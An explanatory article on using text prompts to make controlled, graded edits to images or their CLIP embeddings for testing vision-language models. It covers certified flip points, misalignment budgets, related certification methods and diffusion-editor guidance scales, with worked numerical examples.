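# Using text descriptions to make controlled image edits for testing vision-language models

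## What is a text-specified edit, and what does it test?

A text-specified edit is a change, described in words, to an image or to a model's numerical representation of it. Researchers use these edits to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and either score how well the two match or answer in words. For example, someone who suspects that a VLM recognises dumplings mostly by their outline can give software the word "triangular", have it gradually change a photograph of a dumpling to match, and see when the model's label changes.

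Robustness tests have mostly used changes with a simple formula, such as rotating a picture or adding noise to its pixels. There is no such formula for making a picture "more triangular" or "more like a watercolour". Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that earlier methods for these changes needed a generative model trained on many images for each attribute tested. An attribute is any visual property with a name, such as shape, size, colour, style or background. A vision-language model already connects words with pictures, so a pair of phrases can replace that training data.

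### Two kinds of vision-language model

*Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers, finds that the two dominant designs are models with two encoders and models built around a large language model.

The standard two-encoder model is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The two lists have the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. Training on captioned images moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

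CLIP has no fixed set of classes. The tester supplies one, with a prompt for each label ("A photo of a gyoza.", "A photo of a samosa."), and the model picks the label whose prompt lies closest to the image. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. With every embedding scaled to length one, the cosine equals the inner product, and the whole classifier fits on a line:

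$$f(z) = \arg\max_{c}\,\langle z, u_c\rangle$$

where $z$ is the embedding of the image and $u_c$ the embedding of the prompt for label $c$. Suppose a photograph scores 0.31 against the gyoza prompt and 0.27 against the samosa prompt (invented figures, though of a realistic size). The label is gyoza, and it would still be gyoza if both scores halved, since only their order counts. The label also depends on the list. If the tester leaves "samosa" off it, no edit, however drastic, can turn the gyoza into a samosa.

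Answering models, such as Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL, write text. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that recent ones have converged on a similar design, in which a pretrained vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings and a language model generates a reply from those embeddings and the question. The tester then interprets a written reply instead of a row of similarity scores.

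The same test works for both kinds of model. In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) used pairs of pictures that differ in one object, such as a man feeding an elephant and the same man feeding a giraffe, each with its own caption. For the two-encoder models, they computed the similarities between pictures and captions and checked whether each picture went with its caption. They showed the answering models both options and asked which was right, then repeated the question with the options swapped, because the order affects these models' answers. In English, the best answering model (Qwen 3 VL) got every comparison right on 72.3% of the items, and the best two-encoder model (the large SigLIP 2) did so on 72.2%. The similar scores are probably not just a coincidence, because Manea and colleagues note that Gemma and Qwen use SigLIP 2's vision encoders. A weakness in one kind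 of VLM may therefore well appear in the other.

### A dumpling made more triangular

The running example in Yang and colleagues is a photograph of gyoza, the Japanese dumpling that cooks usually fold into a half-moon. The source is what the picture shows to begin with, and the prompt "A photo of a gyoza" stands for it. The target is the attribute the tester wants more of, here "A photo of triangular gyoza." Between them runs the extent, a number that says how far the edit has gone: 0 for the untouched dumpling, 1 for the full target. CLIP's label stayed at gyoza up to an extent of 0.77 and then became samosa. Testers call such a change a flip. (Yang and colleagues calculated the point exactly, with a proof, or certificate, that the label holds everywhere below it.)

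The flip may not be an error, because samosas are triangular and shape is a reasonable clue to what a pastry is. When the same researchers moved a samosa towards "round", the label went back to gyoza, which suggests that the model has learned a sensible association between shape and dish. A third edit, towards "A soft photo of gyoza", flipped the label to dumplings at 0.63, and a gyoza is a dumpling. A flip therefore shows that the label depends on the attribute, or on something else the edit changed, and the tester has to judge whether it should. For example, a food classifier can reasonably use shape, but a skin-lesion classifier is clearly at fault if its diagnosis flips when a coloured sticker appears beside the mole.

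### Why testers edit pictures instead of collecting them

Counting a model's mistakes on existing photographs of triangular gyoza would be a less controlled test, because photographs differ in many ways at once. CounterAnimal, a collection often used to test CLIP, shows how misleading this can be. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal, each in its usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do decently on the usual scenes and markedly worse on the unusual ones, which is commonly taken to mean that they partly recognise the background rather than just the animal.

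But these are unedited natural photographs, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) stresses, so the pictures on grass show different bears from the pictures on snow, perhaps in odder poses or worse light. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped to the animal, and the gap between the two halves of the collection remained. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), one CLIP model given whole images scored 83.5% on the common scenes and 68.0% on the rare ones, a gap of 15.5 points. With the animal alone, it scored 81.6% and 68.4%, a gap of 13.2 points. Most of what had looked like reliance on background must therefore come from something in the pictures of the animals themselves. CLIP may still use backgrounds, since the same model did far better than chance on the background portion alone, but the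 original drop in accuracy was poor evidence of how much it does.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses a medical example to explain the general difference between observation and intervention. People who take a drug may recover more often than people who don't, but perhaps they were less ill to start with. To find out whether the drug works, we need to know what happens when somebody makes patients take it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised the difference, writes the probability of recovery among people who take the drug as $P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug})$, and the probability of recovery when people are made to take it as $P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug}))$. The two can differ a great deal, and it is a theorem that, in general, no amount of observational data is enough to determine the second.

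Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, tested the interventional approach on a case where the answer was known. They trained three ordinary image classifiers (not VLMs) to tell cats from dogs: one on a normal mix of photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs only, and one on light cats and dark dogs. On test images with the same skew as its training set, the dark-cat model scored 93.9%, higher than the normal model scored on normal photographs. On images with the opposite skew, it scored 45.8%, which is below chance. A tester who had only the first kind of image would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers then took a single photograph of a dog and had an image editor darken its fur step by step. Both skewed models changed their answers. The normal model kept answering "dog", though its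 score for "cat" rose slightly. Darkening the background changed none of the three models' answers. Ten photographs of cats gave the same pattern on average. In this simple case, the method detected the attribute that the researchers had planted and did not flag one that they had not.

Testers can also intervene on images without text instructions. Penzel and Denzler also photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus rotating on a turntable as inputs for CLIP, and they pasted coloured patches into photographs of melanomas. *Concept Regions Matter (2025)* placed each of 33 object classes on the same set of generated backgrounds, so that no background is associated with any one class. These methods all give the tester tighter control than a text instruction does, but they require a new rig or new design work for every attribute. A text instruction saves that labour.

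### Four things that have to agree

Shukla introduces edited images with a hiring experiment in which university staff rated applications for a laboratory job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and favoured John. An image edited in the same way, with one thing changed and the rest held fixed, is a counterfactual image. This kind of edit is harder to make in a photograph than in an application, where the name can be replaced without altering any other text. Folding a half-moon dumpling into a triangle also changes its pleats, its shadow and how much of the plate is visible, and it isn't obvious which of these should be held fixed.

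If an edit changes the model's answer, the tester's interpretation of that change holds only if four things agree: the change the tester intended, the words describing it, the edit actually made, and the change that reaches the model under test.

A prompt can easily describe something other than what the tester intended. "A soft photo of gyoza" describes the look of the photograph, so a tester who meant tender dough would get the wrong edit. Radford and colleagues found that some of the labels in their CLIP prompts were ambiguous, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine) and "boxer" (a dog or an athlete). Size words are also imprecise, because "big" has no agreed scale. To make their classifier more stable, the CLIP researchers averaged the embeddings of prompts containing "big" and prompts containing "small", so that size would matter less. A test of size instead measures the difference between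 two such prompts. Whether that difference contains only size depends on the text encoder. Yang and colleagues warn that prompts which differ in more than the attribute introduce other changes, so they kept all the other words identical.

An edit can be wrong even when its text description is clear. Manea and colleagues checked all 1,260 image pairs from an earlier published test set, in which a generative model had repainted one region of each photograph to match a changed caption. They kept 953 and discarded the rest, nearly a quarter, because the images had visible flaws or the repainting was too faint to justify a different caption. Generative models can also add things that nobody requested. Shukla describes generators that add makeup when they change a person's gender, so a classifier that reacts to the edited picture may be reacting to the makeup.

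Finally, the usual versions of CLIP shrink an image to 224 pixels on a side before processing it, which may erase a subtle change in texture that is clear on the tester's screen. This matters most when the label stays the same after an edit, because the label may not depend on the attribute, or the resizing may have removed the change.

### Moving the embedding or repainting the picture

Testers apply text-specified edits either to the image itself or to the embedding a model computes from it. Penzel and Denzler used a diffusion editor, a generative model that builds images out of noise, to redraw the dog according to a written instruction. The classifiers then processed the new image like any other. Yang and colleagues instead took the embedding that CLIP had computed for the gyoza and shifted it in a direction determined by the two prompts, without making a new image.

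Repainting works on any model that accepts images, including models that answer questions and commercial models whose internals are inaccessible, because the tester needs only the model's output. A person can also inspect the edited image and discard it if, for example, the editor has turned a dog into a wolf. The drawback is that the editor adds a second model to the experiment, with its own biases.

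Shifting the embedding requires no image editor. It is quick, the tester can set the extent of the shift to any value, and the classification rule is simple enough to solve for the extent at which the prediction flips instead of searching for it. The method suits models that classify by similarity, and Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on CLIP. However, it produces no picture, so they looked up the real photographs whose embeddings were nearest to the shifted one. For the triangular gyoza, these included samosas, at similarities of about 0.92, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that the shift had the intended effect.

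Penzel and Denzler argue for repainting the picture rather than shifting its embedding, partly because embeddings mix many properties, so a shift may also change something that nobody can see. Their other argument, which seems more serious, is that if a model never learned some property, two pictures that differ only in that property can produce the same embedding. Repainting the picture then leaves the output unchanged, which is the correct finding. But two different prompts will nearly always supply a direction in which to shift the embedding, whether or not the image encoder responds to the property, so the tester could get an extent, and even a flip, for a property that the model cannot detect in photographs.

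In models like CLIP, image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate parts of their shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. A direction taken from two sentences may therefore not match the direction in which image embeddings move as real dumplings get more triangular. The method depends on that match, which Yang and colleagues list among its limits. Strictly, the flip at 0.77 shows only where CLIP's label changes along a path defined by two sentences. A tester still needs a picture of an actual triangular gyoza to find out whether CLIP would call it a samosa.

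## How do two prompts become an adjustable change to an image's embedding?

Yang and colleagues shift an image's embedding from one prompt towards another by rotating part of the embedding through an adjustable angle and leaving the rest unchanged. The method uses projection and a little trigonometry, and an invented three-dimensional example is enough to show how it works.

### The plane that two prompts span

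Suppose a tester has a photograph of a bowl and suspects that CLIP would classify it as a vase if it were taller. The source prompt is "a photo of a wide bowl" and the target prompt is "a photo of a tall bowl". Suppose also that their embeddings have only three numbers each: $u_a = (1, 0, 0)$ for the source and $u_{a'} = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ for the target. Both have length one, so their inner product, 0.8, is the cosine of the angle between them, and the angle is 36.9°.

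Any two embeddings that point in different directions span a flat plane. Yang and colleagues call it the semantic plane of the pair and give it two perpendicular axes. The first axis is the source prompt itself. The second is the part of the target prompt that the source prompt lacks, stretched to length one:

$$e_1 = u_a, \qquad e_2 = \frac{u_{a'} - \langle u_{a'}, u_a\rangle u_a}{\lVert u_{a'} - \langle u_{a'}, u_a\rangle u_a \rVert}$$

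In the example, the target's component along the source is $(0.8, 0, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 0.6, 0)$, and scaling that to unit length gives $e_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. The first two coordinates therefore span the plane, and the third represents everything in an image that neither prompt describes. Since the prompts differ only in "wide" and "tall", the second axis represents the difference that swapping those words makes to the text encoder's output.

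The method is useful only if similarity to a prompt measures how much of an attribute an image has. Yang and colleagues assume this and offer some evidence for it. They took pairs of image classes, such as two textures or two kinds of flower, and drew a line from the average embedding of one class to the average of the other. Then they scored held-out images by their position along the line. In all four datasets, with 20 pairs in each, the share of images from the second class rose with the score, though more gradually for scenes than for textures. So a single direction can put images in a sensible order. But these directions came from averages of image embeddings, whereas the method takes its direction from text, so the check doesn't test the riskier part of the assumption, which is that a direction taken from text also orders images correctly.

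### Turning part of the embedding

An image's embedding $z$ generally lies outside the plane. Yang and colleagues split it into its shadow on the plane, $z_\parallel$, and a remainder perpendicular to the plane, $z_\perp$. If the photograph of the bowl has the embedding $z = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the shadow is $(0.6, 0, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 0, 0.8)$. Write $r$ for the length of the shadow, here 0.6. The edit rotates the shadow within the plane and adds the remainder back unchanged:

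$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\, e_1 + \sin\varphi\, e_2) + z_\perp$$

The extent of the edit is the angle $\varphi$, measured from the source axis. It starts at $\varphi_a$, the direction in which the shadow already points, so the edit begins exactly at the original photograph's embedding. This bowl starts at 0°, but a photograph of a fairly tall bowl would start at a larger angle. The rotation preserves the shadow's length, so the full embedding keeps length one, like every other embedding that the classifier compares. For this bowl, the formula gives $\gamma(\varphi) = (0.6\cos\varphi,\ 0.6\sin\varphi,\ 0.8)$.

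Yang and colleagues describe the remainder as the part of the image's meaning that is independent of the attribute. But perpendicularity guarantees only that the edit doesn't change the image's similarity to embeddings perpendicular to the plane, and the directions for other visual properties may not be. If captions on the web mention tall vessels mostly alongside flowers, the axis for "tall" may also point partly towards "flowers", and rotating towards it would then add both.

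The tester also has to choose where the rotation stops, either from text or from an image. In the text-specified version, it stops when the shadow points the same way as the target prompt, which is at 36.9° for the bowl. In the image-specified version, the tester supplies a photograph that already shows the target attribute, projects its embedding onto the same plane and stops at the angle of that shadow. If a photograph of a tall bowl had the shadow $(0.5, 0.25, 0)$, the rotation would stop at 26.6°. This version needs one extra picture but no training. It takes only the angle from the extra picture, and everything else in the edited embedding still comes from the original picture.

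### Solving for the flip

Let the classifier choose between "a photo of a bowl", with embedding $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, and "a photo of a vase", with embedding $(0.6, 0.64, 0.48)$. What matters is the margin, the score of one label minus the score of the other. For labels $c$ and $c'$ with prompt embeddings $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$, substituting the rotated embedding gives

$$m_{c,c'}(\varphi) = \langle \gamma(\varphi),\, u_c - u_{c'}\rangle = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$$

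$$A = r\langle e_1, u_c - u_{c'}\rangle, \quad B = r\langle e_2, u_c - u_{c'}\rangle, \quad C = \langle z_\perp, u_c - u_{c'}\rangle$$

The difference between the bowl and vase prompts is $(0.2, -0.64, 0.12)$, so $A = 0.12$, $B = -0.384$ and $C = 0.096$. The label changes where the margin is zero. To find that angle, combine the cosine and the sine into a single shifted cosine:

$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi = R\cos(\varphi - \psi), \qquad R = \sqrt{A^2 + B^2}, \quad \psi = \operatorname{atan2}(B, A)$$

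Here atan2 returns the angle of a point from its two coordinates. The margin is zero when $\cos(\varphi - \psi) = -C/R$. For the bowl, $R = 0.402$ and $\psi = -72.6°$, and the only solution between 0° and 36.9° is 31.2°. The prediction therefore flips from bowl to vase 0.845 of the way through the range.

| Angle | Fraction of the range | Score for "bowl" | Score for "vase" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
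| 0° | 0 | 0.960 | 0.744 | 0.216 |
| 20° | 0.54 | 0.931 | 0.854 | 0.077 |
| 31.2° | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0 |
| 36.9° | 1 | 0.864 | 0.902 | −0.038 |

$A$ and $B$ determine how the margin changes as the embedding turns, and their formulas contain only text embeddings apart from the scaling factor $r$. The photograph contributes the starting angle, the size of the effect and the constant $C$, which is the advantage the rest of the image gives to one label. In the example, $B$ is strongly negative because the vase prompt has a large component (0.64) along the "tall" axis and the bowl prompt has none. The flip towards "vase" therefore reflects how the text encoder relates "tall" to "vase". The triangular gyoza may have become a samosa for a similar reason, because captions connect triangles with samosas. The calculation doesn't show that CLIP's image encoder learned the same association.

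With more than two labels, the same procedure applies to every pair. A list of 101 dishes has 5,050 pairs, and each pair's margin crosses zero at most twice in a full turn. Yang and colleagues collect all the crossings within the range, sort them and read off the winning label in each interval between crossings. Many crossings only swap two losing labels and don't change the winner. The certificate is the resulting list of intervals and their winning labels. It is complete, meaning it covers every extent in the range and misses no flip.

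A tester could get an approximate answer by trying a few dozen extents, but could miss a narrow interval between two of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows this with a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. As the distance to an approaching plane varied, every sampled point in one stretch gave "weak left", but an exact calculation along the same line found a band within that stretch where the output was a strong left turn.

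The certificate also yields a summary number, the prediction invariance probability. It is the fraction of the range on which the original label holds:

$$P = \frac{\text{total length of the intervals that keep the original label}}{\varphi_{a'} - \varphi_a}$$

The probability is 0.845 for the bowl. For the two gyoza edits, it equals the extent of the flip, which is 0.77 for "triangular" and 0.63 for "soft". The word "probability" is a little misleading because it refers to an extent drawn evenly from the range of angles. A value of 0.77 doesn't mean that CLIP would recognise 77% of triangular gyoza.

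The two numbers are fractions of different ranges, and the target prompt sets the length of each range, so they also don't show that the gyoza label depends more on softness than on shape. If the tester of the bowl had written "an extremely tall bowl" and its embedding had been $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the plane and the flip at 31.2° would have been the same, but the range would have run to 53.1° and the reported flip would have moved from 0.845 to 0.59. With a milder prompt, or the reference photograph at 26.6°, the range would have ended before 31.2° and the tester would have seen no flip. A tester who compares attributes should therefore report the angles along with the fractions.

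The rotation also moves a real CLIP embedding only a little. A photograph that scores 0.31 against the source prompt, a realistic figure for CLIP, has a shadow about 0.31 long and a remainder about 0.95 long. If the two prompts have a similarity of 0.9, the fully edited embedding still has a similarity of about 0.99 to the original. On these figures, the "triangular" gyoza embedding would still be much closer to the original half-moon dumpling (about 0.99) than to the retrieved samosas (about 0.92). This makes the retrieved samosas weaker evidence that the embedding now describes a triangle. The label can still change, because the scores of competing labels often differ by only a few hundredths.

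### How much error the guarantee can absorb

The certificate is exact for points on the path. The embedding of an actual tall bowl would probably lie somewhat off it, because a taller bowl also casts a different shadow and hides more of the table, and these things change $z_\perp$. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a misalignment budget, $\delta$. Around each point of the path, they consider every embedding of length one that lies within a distance $\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths), any such embedding $e$ satisfies

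$$\left|\langle e, u_c - u_{c'}\rangle - m_{c,c'}(\varphi)\right| \le \delta\,\lVert u_c - u_{c'}\rVert$$

The right-hand side is a tolerance. If the winning label's score exceeds every other label's by more than the tolerance for that label, every embedding in the surrounding region has the same winning label. If the margin over any other label is smaller than its tolerance, the winning label may change, and the certificate marks that extent as uncertain.

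In the bowl example, the two class prompts are 0.681 apart. With $\delta = 0.05$, the tolerance is 0.034. The margin falls to that value at 26.2°, so the guarantee of "bowl" ends there, 5° before the label flips on the path itself. From 26.2° to 36.2° either label is possible, and over the last fraction of a degree "vase" is guaranteed. One label is guaranteed on about 73% of the range. With $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee of "bowl" ends at 21.3°, "vase" is never guaranteed, and that share drops to 58%. Once $\delta$ passes 0.317, neither label is guaranteed, even for the unedited photograph.

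The budget covers any small enough error, in any direction, whether it comes from an imprecise word, a mismatch between text and image embeddings, or a remainder that should have moved. But the tester has to supply $\delta$, and Yang and colleagues did not estimate a realistic value, which they say would take further annotation and calibration. Instead, they tried a series of assumed values on a subset of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), for changes of colour, style, texture and background. At each extent, they also sampled embeddings from the surrounding region and checked whether the label changed.

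As $\delta$ grew, the share of the range with a guaranteed label shrank for all four attributes. Within the guaranteed share, the sampled embeddings almost always kept the label. This suggests that the software works but adds little support for the theory, because the proof already rules out a label change there. Over the whole range, the label held for most samples, including at many extents that the certificate marked as uncertain, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the bound is conservative but reliable. Another possible explanation is that a random step in a space of several hundred dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it hardly ever heads straight for the boundary between two labels. The errors that text introduces may be systematic, in which case random samples would understate the risk of a label change.

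A realistic $\delta$ might be about 0.4, the distance corresponding to a similarity of 0.92, like that of the photographs nearest to the triangular gyoza. Suppose the leading label is ahead by 0.04 (for example, 0.31 against 0.27) and the two class prompts have a similarity of 0.8. The guarantee then holds only up to a $\delta$ of about 0.06. These figures are rough, and a photograph of a real triangular gyoza might lie closer to the path than the ones in the dataset did. Still, they suggest that a $\delta$ large enough to cover actual photographs would often leave nothing certified. Yang and colleagues define $\delta$ as a bound on the distance between an image and its matching text, which is stricter still, since that distance is 1.17 at a similarity of 0.31. They acknowledge that the bound can be very conservative when the modality gap is large.

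A certificate therefore does not cover a photograph whose embedding lies outside the region around the path, even if the photograph fits the target prompt well. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their results as guarantees under arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use. The certificate is more useful as a precise description of how one set of scores behaves, which a tester can compare across labels, prompts and models.

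### Lines between images and generated faces

The idea of solving for flips along a path came from work on networks that have no text encoder. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine is an exact calculation for piecewise-linear networks, whose units mostly follow simple rules, such as passing on positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. Along a straight line of inputs, such a network's output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches. ExactLine finds every switching point, layer by layer.

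One example is a tiny network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects steady raises to $50,000 at age 30. The approval score is zero until age 23.3, the premium is zero from age 26.7, and both change linearly between those ages. These two switching points describe the network's behaviour over all ten years. Larger networks have more switching points, but calculating them often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

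ExactLine is hard to use for testing shape or style because the images on a straight line between two photographs, such as one of a wide bowl and one of a tall bowl, are double exposures, with both bowls faintly visible halfway. If the model's prediction flips there, the bowl's height may not be the cause. ExactLine also needs both photographs, while the text-specified rotation needs only the first. Yang and colleagues used ExactLine as their baseline, and in most of their comparisons the rotation stayed closer to sequences of gradually changing pictures. But the version of CLIP they tested is a transformer whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, so Sotoudeh and Thakur's guarantee doesn't carry over to it directly. Yang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the method.

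Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, avoided the double exposures by drawing the line between compressed codes for the images. They trained one network to compress photographs of faces into short codes and another to turn the codes back into faces. When they moved in a straight line from the code for a photograph to the code for its mirror image, the decoded pictures showed a head turning. Their verifier, ApproxLine, follows that line through the decoder and then through a network that detects 40 facial attributes. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, so ApproxLine replaces clusters of short segments with boxes that contain them, which loses some precision but never misses a change.

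None of the 40 attributes describes the pose of the head, so ideally the detector's answers should not change as the head turns. Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of them stayed the same throughout the turn. In another test, they added a moustache using a direction computed from about 80,000 training images, and proved that 30 attributes stayed the same. "No beard" kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path, which shows how tight the bounds can be, although a change in that answer is hardly a fault when a moustache is being added. The proof covers the decoder and the detector together. If an attribute changes, either the detector is fragile or the decoder has altered the face, and a tester can tell which only by assuming that one of them is reliable.

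Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, objected to interpolating between two images. The tester needs an image of each end state, so making a lying dog stand requires a picture of the same dog standing. The images in between may also change in unintended ways, such as a face switching gender as the head turns. They may also overshoot the intended change, such as by showing a 90° rotation between an image and its copy rotated by 30°.

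Yuan and colleagues' own system, GCERT, changes the generator to prevent this. It calculates how small changes to an image's code alter the image, and separates those effects into perpendicular directions, so that moving along one can open the eyes without affecting the mouth. For high-resolution faces it found about 35 such directions. It also retrains the generator with an added penalty that keeps each intermediate image between its two neighbours. For geometric changes such as rotation and scaling, Yuan and colleagues measured the outlines of objects in thousands of intermediate images, and all of them stayed within the intended limits. No comparable measurement exists for changes such as opening the eyes, so they relied on inspecting the images.

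GCERT cannot certify a change that is missing from its generator's training data. For example, a generator trained only on faces with closed eyes has no direction for opening them until someone retrains it on more photographs. A text prompt avoids this retraining, but a generator has the advantage of producing a picture for every point on its path, so a tester can see when an edit has gone wrong.

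### Directions from text, without a certificate

Before Yang and colleagues, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) took directions from pairs of prompts in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*. They subtracted the embedding of "A photo of object" from that of a prompt with a concept added, such as "A photo of striped object", and scaled the difference to length one. Their method, CounTEX, adds many of these directions to an image's embedding at once, each with its own weight. An optimiser adjusts the weights until the classifier gives a chosen label. The final weights serve as an explanation. For a photograph of a polar bear and the target label "grizzly bear", they show how much "brown" to add and how much "snow" to take away. CounTEX also works on classifiers other than CLIP, through two small networks that translate embeddings into CLIP's space and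 back.

For a single concept, the geometry is close to that of the rotation, because the difference between two prompts lies in the plane they span. Adding the scaled difference between "tall bowl" and "wide bowl" to the photograph in the earlier example flips the label at a weight of 0.32, when the shadow is at 31.5° instead of 31.2°. The main difference is that CounTEX stops at the first set of weights that produces the desired label. This doesn't establish what happens at the points before or after, or show that changing one attribute alone would produce the same label.

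Kim and colleagues checked their explanations against two of their datasets that list the attributes of every class. They measured how often a concept that belongs only to the target class received a higher weight than one that belongs only to the original class, where guessing would give 0.5. For a CLIP-based classifier of animals, CounTEX, which takes its directions from text, scored 0.81, against 0.64 for an earlier method that learned its directions from a modest set of example images. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier that needed the translation networks, the scores were 0.73 and 0.58. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a later method of this kind that draws its concepts from each individual image and checks for "explanation collapse", in which different images get the same explanation.

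Kim and colleagues also tested one explanation by editing the image itself. Their CLIP-based classifier had labelled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros, and the weights suggested that adding "water" and removing "field" would correct the label. They used a text-guided image editor to replace the field behind the animal with water, and the classifier then labelled the new image as a hippopotamus.

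## How does an instruction become a graded edit of the picture?

The editor that put water behind the hippopotamus made the change in a single step. A tester who wants to know how strong an edit must be before a model's answer flips needs a series of pictures between the original and the finished edit. Producing them requires a dial, meaning any setting that makes the same edit weaker or stronger. Ideally, equal steps of the dial would change the picture by equal amounts, but few dials come close to this.

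### From noise to an edited picture

Most editors are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. They work on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. To train such a model, developers mix the latent $x$ of a real picture with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

The latent is clean at $t = 0$ and pure noise at $t = 1$. The network receives $z_t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon - x$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.5 and its noise is −1.0. At $t = 0.7$ the mixture is −0.55, and the correct prediction is −1.5. Subtracting 0.7 times this prediction from the mixture recovers the clean value, −0.55 − 0.7 × (−1.5) = 0.5.

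A perfect prediction would therefore finish the picture in one step. But almost pure noise could have come from many different pictures, and the network's first prediction is roughly their average. So the editor takes a small step, makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner latent and repeats. *FlowSlider* (Endo, Hao and Sumi, 2026) uses 28 steps, which is typical. Older diffusion models add the noise on a different schedule and predict the noise itself, but the loop is the same.

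In an instruction editor such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext, the network also receives the latent of the source picture and the instruction at every step. It has learned which parts to change and which to reproduce from examples of pictures before and after an edit. It regenerates the whole picture, including the background, so the plate under a dumpling may change even when the edit is meant to change only the dumpling.

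Two older systems led to this design. Prompt-to-Prompt (2022) used cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of a prompt influences each part of the picture. An editor that keeps the maps for "a photo of a white horse on the grass" and swaps "white" for "brown" gets a brown horse in roughly the same pose. This worked on pictures the model had generated itself. For a photograph, the editor first had to work backwards to noise that would reproduce it, using an approximate procedure called inversion. InstructPix2Pix (2023) removed the need for inversion. Its developers had a language model write instructions, used Prompt-to-Prompt to generate matching pairs of pictures, and trained an existing diffusion model on the instructions and pictures, as Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) recount in *Kontinuous Kontext*.

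### Turning up the guidance

Diffusion models tend to follow their text only loosely, and the usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the instruction $c$ and another with empty text $\varnothing$, and the editor exaggerates the difference:

$$\bar e = e(z, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl(e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for one number in the latent without text and 0.34 with "make the dog's fur dark", a difference of 0.04. A scale of 0 removes the text's effect and gives 0.30, a scale of 1 gives the prediction with text, 0.34, and scales of 7 and 15 give 0.58 and 0.90.

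This makes the guidance scale an obvious way to control the strength of an edit, and Penzel and Denzler raised it from 1 to 15 to darken the dog in their picture. But the editor already applies the instruction at a scale of 1, so the series doesn't begin at the original photograph. The formula is also linear in $s$ only within a single step. Each step's result is the input to the next, where a slightly different latent leads to different predictions. Over 28 steps these differences can cancel out, build up or switch the picture to a different composition.

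An editor also has to stay close to the source picture, so InstructPix2Pix has a second guidance term. With $c_I$ for the source image and $c_T$ for the text, the prediction becomes

$$\bar e = e(z, \varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\,\bigl(e(z, c_I, \varnothing) - e(z, \varnothing, \varnothing)\bigr) + s_T\,\bigl(e(z, c_I, c_T) - e(z, c_I, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

If both scales are 1, everything cancels except the ordinary prediction $e(z, c_I, c_T)$. In the example, assume that the network predicts 0.10 of the 0.30 with neither input and that the source image adds the other 0.20. At a text scale of 1, the text contributes 0.04, a fifth of the source image's share. At 15, it contributes 0.60, three times the source image's share. Raising the text scale therefore reduces the source image's relative influence, and side effects may grow along with the intended change. The tester can raise $s_I$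 to compensate, but then two settings change at once.

Endo and colleagues tested whether raising the guidance scale steadily strengthens an edit. They collected 250 photographs with edits that allow degrees, such as ageing a face or changing the season, and applied them with FlowEdit, a method that takes a source prompt and a target prompt. They raised the target prompt's guidance scale from 1.5 to 9.5 over five settings. A step counted as progress if the new picture was at least as close to the target text as the last one, according to CLIP, and at least as far from the original, according to DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Only 21% of the steps passed, close to the 25% expected if each condition were met independently half the time. With FLUX.1 Kontext, 32% passed. Penzel and Denzler's assumption that equal steps in the scale produce equal steps in the property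 therefore looks unsafe for newer editors, although they used a different editor from these two, and FlowEdit's edits were weak, which left little progress to detect.

FlowSlider, the alternative that Endo and colleagues propose, needs no training. They split FlowEdit's update into two parts. The steering part is the difference between the predictions for the target prompt and the source prompt, both made from the same latent. The fidelity part is the difference between the source-prompt predictions for the edited latent and the original one, and it holds the result near the photograph. The dial multiplies only the steering part:

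$$V_s = V_{\text{fid}} + s\,V_{\text{steer}}$$

They found that the two parts are nearly perpendicular, so increasing the steering barely affects fidelity. When they multiplied only the steering part, 83% of the steps passed, compared with 37% when they multiplied both parts.

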